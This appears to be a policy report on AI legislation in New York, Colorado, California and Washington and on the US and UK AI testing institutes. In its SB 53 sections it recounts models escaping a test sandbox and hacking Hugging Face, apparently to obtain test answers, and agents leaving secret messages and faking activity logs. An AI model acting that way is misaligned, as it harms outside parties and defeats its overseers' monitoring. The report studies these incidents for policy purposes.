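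Accounts differ over when the RAISE Act lost two other duties. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, attributes the loss of an annual outside audit and a section protecting whistleblowers to the March amendment. But both were in an earlier version of the bill and were removed before the legislature passed it, so the governor's negotiations can't explain their loss. Anyone who compares only the passed and amended texts will miss this earlier weakening.

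The effective date has caused similar confusion. The law as it now stands takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 developers still have no duties under it. The passed text was to take effect 90 days after signature, so the law firm Alston & Bird gave the date as 19 March 2026. CIO Dive, reporting on the signing in December 2025, gave the 1 January 2027 date from the final deal. On paper, the stronger text may have been in force for eight days before Hochul signed its replacement.

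### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a much broader law in May 2024, but none of its main duties ever took effect. The Colorado AI Act, or SB 24-205, dealt with discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls it the first comprehensive state AI statute, though it was not aimed at catastrophic risk. Its opponents included AI developers and the federal government. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect.

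The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a revision and postponed the start to 30 June 2026. Then Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the US Justice Department brought its own challenge. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

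The legislature replaced the act before the court could decide the case. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that senators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May and that Polis signed it on 14 May. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. The old law would have required organisations that used high-risk systems to take steps to prevent discrimination. The new one mostly requires them to tell people when software influences an important decision, correct wrong data and offer a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing.

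As of December 2026, Colorado's old act is gone and the new one is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, more than two and a half years after the state first legislated. The attorney general must adopt rules on some of the required notices by that date. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups were still asking for changes to the draft rules in October and objecting to the tight timetable. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the start again.

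### Reversal from Washington

Presidents can undo their predecessors' AI policies much faster than legislatures can. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to notify the federal government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress.

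However, drafters in California and New York used the same reporting threshold as the order, 10^26 computing operations. CSIS adds that EU negotiators took the order's threshold as a benchmark when writing their own rules. A revoked policy can therefore still influence later laws, although in this case the federal government lost the reports.

State laws are harder for a president to remove, because an order alone cannot displace them. Courts can strike them down if they conflict with federal law or the Constitution, and Congress can displace them by statute, which Republican leaders tried to get it to do in 2025. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed that December.

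Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reviews what followed. The White House sent Congress a proposal for a national standard in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

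The most serious proposals in Congress came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that their first version would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted that the preemption would override a California law on disclosing training data, and that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of feedback and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

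| Attempt | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Sends federal lawyers to court against state AI laws and restricts some funding | In force, but no court has decided whether Colorado's law was preempted |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | A recommendation, not a law |
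| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on state rules for developing AI models | Never passed; the sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Treats some state laws as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bars new state duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Not passed; Trahan has proposed protecting stronger state laws |

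None of these attempts has legally invalidated a state AI law. Federal pressure can still work indirectly, since Colorado rewrote its act while the Justice Department's challenge was pending. It is unclear how much that pressure mattered, because Polis and many legislators had wanted to revise the act since 2024.

Preemption also does not necessarily increase risk. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, which California and New York do not. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a federal power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. If the federal agency used that power well, the country could be safer even without some state rules. But if Congress displaced the state laws and the agency lacked staff or political support, companies would face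 weaker rules in practice than they do now.

Much therefore depends on whether federal law sets a ceiling, which state rules cannot exceed, or a floor, which states can add to but not go below. Trahan's revised summary of 19 November calls for a floor, though someone would have to decide which state laws count as "more protective". The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced. The Democrats will then control the House, which makes a ceiling less likely but does not determine what the Senate or the president would accept.

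### What makes a law last

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) argues that a reform lasts when it changes the politics around it, and uses this to explain why airline deregulation lasted better than the 1986 tax reform. Deregulation abolished the agency that had set fares, and airlines then built their routes and businesses around competition, so few people had both the means and the motive to restore the old system. The tax reform removed many tax breaks but left Congress free to grant new ones, and lobbyists soon returned to ask for them.

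Colorado's act was vulnerable in this way. Because legislators kept postponing it, no regulator had begun enforcing it, no applicant had used it to challenge a decision, and companies had less reason to spend money on compliance. When legislators replaced the act, hardly anyone lost a benefit they already had. Although a long delay before a law takes effect gives companies time to prepare, opponents can use that time to attack the law before it has defenders.

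SB 53 is in a better position because its duties have applied since 1 January 2026 and large developers have had to write the required documents. Cooley thinks companies can use largely the same compliance programme in New York. A company that has already paid for such a programme saves little from repeal and may want its competitors to bear the same cost. New York's new office will also receive fees from developers, although a later legislature could change that.

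Who holds power later also affects whether a policy survives. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them. Executive Order 14110 fits this pattern, though a new president could end it alone. Colorado's act does not fit it. The original law did not survive even though Democrats controlled the state throughout, the same governor signed both it and the later law, and Senator Robert Rodriguez was a lead sponsor of each.

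How long a law lasts can also be a poor sign of its effect. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals on frontier AI have mostly failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do have become law. Like the shallow treaties described earlier, such laws may last because they require little. Illinois's SB 315, which the state approved in 2026, is a partial exception because it requires an outside evaluation, a duty that California's legislators had removed. If that requirement survives until companies must comply, it will be better evidence of progress than another disclosure law.

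## What the law covers: California's SB 53 and the incidents it missed

SB 53 has survived so far, but that helps only if its definitions and thresholds cover what is dangerous. They determine which companies and models fall under the law and which events trigger a duty. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The law is meant for companies like OpenAI, but a state official concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack.

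### Which companies and models fall under SB 53

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must count fine-tuning and other later training, so they can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

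| | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Published safety framework | Not required | Required, and the company must follow it |
| Risks from models used internally | No regular report | Summary to the state, normally every three months |
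| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold must therefore report a critical safety incident, but the act sets no penalty if it fails to. A company with billions in revenue has no duties under the act if its models stay below the threshold, however dangerous they are. In the act's findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law.

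Large developers write their own safety frameworks. The act lists ten subjects for them to address, including how they decide that a model's abilities are dangerous, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect model weights from theft. It sets no minimum standard for any of these. But once a company has published its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow it. Skipping an outside test therefore breaks the law if the company promised one before every release, but not if it promised only to consider outside tests. This gives companies a reason to make few promises and to word them vaguely. They can also change their promises later, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

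The whistleblower rules apply only to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a covered employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

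An engineer who notices a danger while doing other work gets none of these new protections, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. Late amendments also excluded contractors, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. Winshell (2025) criticised these changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The rules are still broader than the incident-reporting duty in one important way, because a covered employee can disclose a danger before it has hurt anyone.

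### What counts as catastrophic

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
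- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. A company could also argue that the words "single incident" exclude damage spread across many attacks. If a model carried out a hundred separate attacks that each caused $20 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

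According to a summer 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths, so the final law is broader on this point. A high threshold makes some sense for a duty to prepare for disasters, but much less for a duty to report incidents, because the state would almost certainly learn of 50 deaths without a report.

### The Hugging Face attack, clause by clause

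To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

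Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". According to Mission Local, the office later added that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of critical safety incident | The July attack |
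|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded control, but the reported damage was nowhere near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
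| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Only the deception clause could apply without actual harm. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each part of that clause for LawAI in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found all of them uncertain.

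In July it was hard to establish whether the models had deceived OpenAI by hiding their behaviour or had just used every available means to solve the task. An investigation published in late August by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, makes deception more likely. It found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow had given the state's view in August before the investigation was published.

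The act's exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena thought the exception arguably did not apply. Their reading fits the text better than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

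They thought the last requirement, a materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet. No one was hurt, the financial damage was limited, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities arguably raises the risk a little. But the act names unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, and the models had just done both. Given the evidence from August, OpenAI could reasonably have filed a report under the deception clause. A good lawyer could still defend not filing, and the company is the first to decide whether a report is required.

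Arnold and Llerena also point out that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event shows a higher risk, until they have the details a report is supposed to provide. The act's findings say that timely reports should help the government respond when dangerous abilities emerge, which requires reports of near misses.

A report might not have told the state much anyway. It need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. OpenAI voluntarily published more than that, but it set the limits of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Arnold and Llerena therefore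 want officials to have the power to investigate, as well as a wider definition of an incident.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also entered other organisations' systems without permission. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. The public knows about them because the companies chose to disclose them, and nobody outside the companies knows how many others there have been. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so their laws may have the same gap.

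### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September he was calling the narrower approach a mistake and telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued over "demonstrably", much as they could now argue over "materially" in SB 53.

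A report after the attack wouldn't have prevented it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI made the stronger argument that the vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have let California start building a system of mandatory audits and require companies to take more precautions against losing control. It is impossible to know whether an annual audit would have found the weakness in OpenAI's sandbox. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret it, and Khanna said that regulation should come from the federal government.

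Part of the problem arose after the veto, while legislators were writing SB 53. The September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly records that late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. Before Newsom signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators had weakened the duty to report hacking.

### The case for starting narrow

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a detailed guide to SB 53. The guide starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. Because AI changes quickly, early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their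 own safety practices, makes them disclose what they do, and gives officials some means of checking. Several contributors to the guide have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

A narrow law also costs less to obey. The act's findings mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and strict security can be expensive. OpenAI said that tightening security after the attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Requiring the same security of every developer could drive some out of the market.

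These are good arguments for light duties, but not for a narrow definition of an incident. A short report takes a company little effort, and a law designed to gather evidence should gather it before a disaster. Arnold and Llerena argue that the lighter the report, the more kinds of event a law can reasonably include. Carnegie's guide also says that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

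A better reason for caution is that a duty to report every deceptive act could overwhelm a small state office with trivial cases, since METR has found that AI models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report most events periodically and in aggregate, and report only the most urgent ones quickly. Officials would still have to decide which events are trivial, but they would at least be able to see them.

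### Proposals to widen the law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. It defined a serious incident as behaviour that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

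That wording fits the Hugging Face attack closely, but it may be too narrow. It would probably not cover the incident in which another OpenAI model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, since KQED's account mentions no threat to confidential information. It would also not cover agents that interfere only with their own developer's monitoring. OpenAI reported such interference in October, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). SB 53's existing deception clause comes closer to covering that case. An amendment would cover more incidents if it made loss of control reportable whether or not anyone is injured, as Arnold and Llerena propose.

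OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an expert's view that stricter rules might protect OpenAI's lead, because competitors would find the costs harder to absorb. This is a reason to examine the security requirements carefully, but it matters less for incident reports, which cost every company little.

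Newsom's office answered critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But the required review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that failed in July. The legislature would also have to pass any changes the department recommends. Arnold and Llerena instead want an agency to have limited authority to revise the reporting rules itself.

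Newsom issued an executive order in September that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a release from the governor's office, describes the resulting recommendations, published on 18 November. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

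None of this is law yet. Newsom has signed two related bills, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one on a state registry of AI auditors, but neither changes which incidents developers must report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has promised a package of bills as soon as the legislature is back in session, according to Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026), published after an October hearing on SB 53. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Until a bill passes, another attack like the one in July could go unreported.

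### Scoring the coverage of 21 policies

Other AI governance documents also have gaps. One analyst scored 21 prominent ones, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit and AI companies' own safety policies, on 29 kinds of risk. A document received 0 if it didn't mention a risk, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average was 0.64. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight broad categories, 58% of the 168 combinations of document and category scored 0 and only 2% scored 3. Alignment and control had the highest average, 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, 0.30.

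The analyst acknowledged that the scale can't distinguish a well-drafted provision from a poor one, and that a 3 reflects what a policy tries to do, regardless of its effect. The scores count only what the documents mandate, so hints and aspirations earn little. The results contain at least one inconsistency. The analyst states that no company policy scored a 3 on any risk, so no company's average could exceed 2, but Anthropic's voluntary policy averages 2.3 in two categories.

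The overall average is also a poor guide to whether any rule covers a given risk. If each risk had one strong law that scored 3 and the other 20 documents ignored it, every risk would be covered but the average would be only 0.14. Many documents have a limited purpose, and omitting unemployment isn't a flaw in a policy on biological weapons. The low average shows that most documents don't address most risks, which would matter less if a few good laws covered the worst ones.

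High scores can be just as misleading. SB 53 has a clause on loss of control, and the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to report such an incident. That would earn a 3 on the analyst's scale, but the clause did not apply when OpenAI's models escaped and attacked another company.

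## Safety institutes renamed, redirected and sidelined

A wider definition of an incident would bring more reports to officials, but someone in government still has to understand them and be able to act. CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain have staff who can test advanced models themselves, and campaigners have counted the founding of such institutes as a success. To do its job, an agency also needs five things that its founding does not guarantee:

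- a mandate that politicians can't easily rewrite
- enough money and skilled staff to keep up with new models
- access to models, preferably before release and without the safeguards that hide what they can do
- freedom to publish its findings, including those that embarrass a company or the government
- influence, so that companies or officials sometimes decide differently because of a test.

CAISI signed new agreements to test three companies' models in May 2026, but in June the Trump administration stopped it from publishing assessments.

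### A mission without a statute

The US AI Safety Institute began with President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. After President Trump revoked that order, the institute stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Because no statute set out its tasks, the new administration could change them without asking Congress.

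At first the administration planned to keep "safety" in the name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported in May 2025 that an early draft of the announcement gave the institute largely the same responsibilities. The institute had only just avoided major staff cuts. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a new mission.

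Lutnick's mission for CAISI kept much of the institute's Biden-era work, including testing new models and working with companies on evaluation and standards. But Lutnick, who had said of AI models a few days earlier, "we're not going to regulate it," also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to assess foreign AI systems. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists two further tasks: guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and ensuring US dominance of international AI standards.

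Under its mission, the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. The mission mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems, yet the models that escaped and attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company. Because the examples are introduced by "such as", the centre can also work on loss of control, and it has done so. According to NIST, it has since published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models.

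In autumn 2026 the administration renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this time the mission hardly changed. The current text, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, replaces "AI" with "SI" but otherwise closely follows the list that SSTI, a non-profit that covers innovation policy, reproduced in 2025. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government has adopted the term "super intelligence", though some experts find it more aspirational than accurate.

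### Access to models

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. Its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models.

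Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn little about how well it could write one, and the public may later find ways around the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part. Outside researchers have a hard time getting this level of access.

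These agreements are voluntary, however. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer is an AI policy news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Without those details, outsiders find it harder to judge whether a company has done what it agreed to do.

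One slower project continued through both renamings. In February 2025 the institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem that Scale released in October 2026. The government chose the subject, and the questions concern methods that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on a test can score well on it without having the skill.

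Scale ran about 30 advanced models on DualChem. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway, and the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. These results are useful to a government, but the first benchmark took 20 months to appear, and developers released several generations of models in that time.

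### Two directors and a halt to publication

In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

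While Fall was in charge, Trump gave important testing work to other agencies. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, he told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The administration planned to vet these models 30 days before release, according to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an annotated copy of the order from the Washington think tank CNAS.

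A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the instruction as a pause while the administration carried out the order. A tester can publish how capable a model is without detailing how it breaks into computers. There is a reasonable case for keeping those details secret, since they could help an attacker.

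The halt drew objections from the president's own party. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House in a letter of 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible and work with the NSA (Senator Budd's office, 2026). His main argument was about competition with China, and he noted that American businesses had learned from CAISI's reports about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

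Publication partly resumed. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, rated the Chinese model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then seven months old. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, followed six days later. In one exercise, testers told models to attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

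*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, nevertheless described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. That is too sweeping, because the centre published the July assessments and a draft guide, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps a user. The description is closer to the truth for individual American models, which matter most. The recent public assessments have covered Chinese models, which are less capable than the American ones according to CAISI's own results.

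### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, two of the most capable models then available. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A government might want its own testers for such decisions, but according to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved.

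CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions of Mythos, and none of them worked for CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but the Commerce Department helped restore access because of pressure from Bessent and Wiles.

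This account relies on unnamed sources and reconstructs private discussions, so it may understate CAISI's contribution. CAISI's tests might have helped to alarm people in the first place. Still, CAISI had the staff, the model and the results, and the officials who argued over the outcome apparently did not treat those results as decisive. CAISI also had no legal power to block the models, though its parent, the Commerce Department, did.

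The administration has since moved the centre closer to the people who make such decisions. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

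Some observers hope the move will bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Both could happen, because a tester who works for the president's advisers is more likely to be heard but less free to contradict them in public. The centre's role is also hard to check. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models before release in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

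### Ten million dollars and an unfinished bill

CAISI has about $15 million to spend in 2026. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, and the rest comes from a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The appropriation is no larger than the $10 million that the Center for AI Safety celebrated in 2024, although there are now many more models to test and they are much more capable.

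The centre is small but its staff are well regarded. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. The Associated Press reports that some employees have left. Even a few departures can matter at a centre this small, and companies can offer the remaining experts much higher pay than a government can.

A bill in Congress would establish the centre in law for the first time. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how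 many technical experts the centre can hire. Transformer explains that a House rule barred the committee from authorising more than $20 million.

By early December the bill had not become law, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Even if it passes, it would only authorise the funding. Appropriators would still decide each year how much to provide, and could keep providing $10 million.

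A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a stable job, but it would probably have made less difference to the events of 2026. According to Transformer, the bill mostly lets the centre continue what it does now, so the White House could still remove a director it disliked or ignore a test result. The draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan that circulated in June went further. It would have moved the centre out of NIST and had it license independent auditors. Frontier developers would have had to hire these auditors but could have ignored their recommendations.

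Some members of the House committee have also discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, State or War. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling a leading company that its product is dangerous. The bill would commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST, which would at least postpone the decision.

### The British institute

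UK AISI also lost "safety" from its name in 2025, but it has done better than CAISI on most of the five counts. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. The ratios differ mainly because the Associated Press leaves out the loan. Both imply that UK AISI has about $80–90 million a year.

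| | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Set by the commerce secretary, with no statute | National security and public safety, with no regulatory powers |
| Money and staff | About $15 million in 2026, including a loan | Almost six times the money and over three times the staff |
| Access to models | Agreements with five large American developers | Agreements with several of the same developers |
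| Freedom to publish | Halted in June 2026, partly resumed in July for Chinese models | Publishes on American models and on its own mistakes |
| Influence on decisions | Small in the disputes of June 2026 | Findings in companies' system cards, and close links to other parts of government |

The contrast is sharpest in what the public can read. In April 2026, UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, about two months before Washington restricted Mythos. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already compiled two years of its test results. The institute also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine tests, which makes its reports of companies' failures more credible.

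Companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and risks. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI, its American counterpart. This is good evidence that developers take UK AISI's findings seriously. It is weaker evidence that CAISI found nothing, because CAISI's agreements allow classified tests, whose results a company could not publish. CyberScoop also reported OpenAI's statement that earlier work with CAISI gave it insights into two new vulnerabilities.

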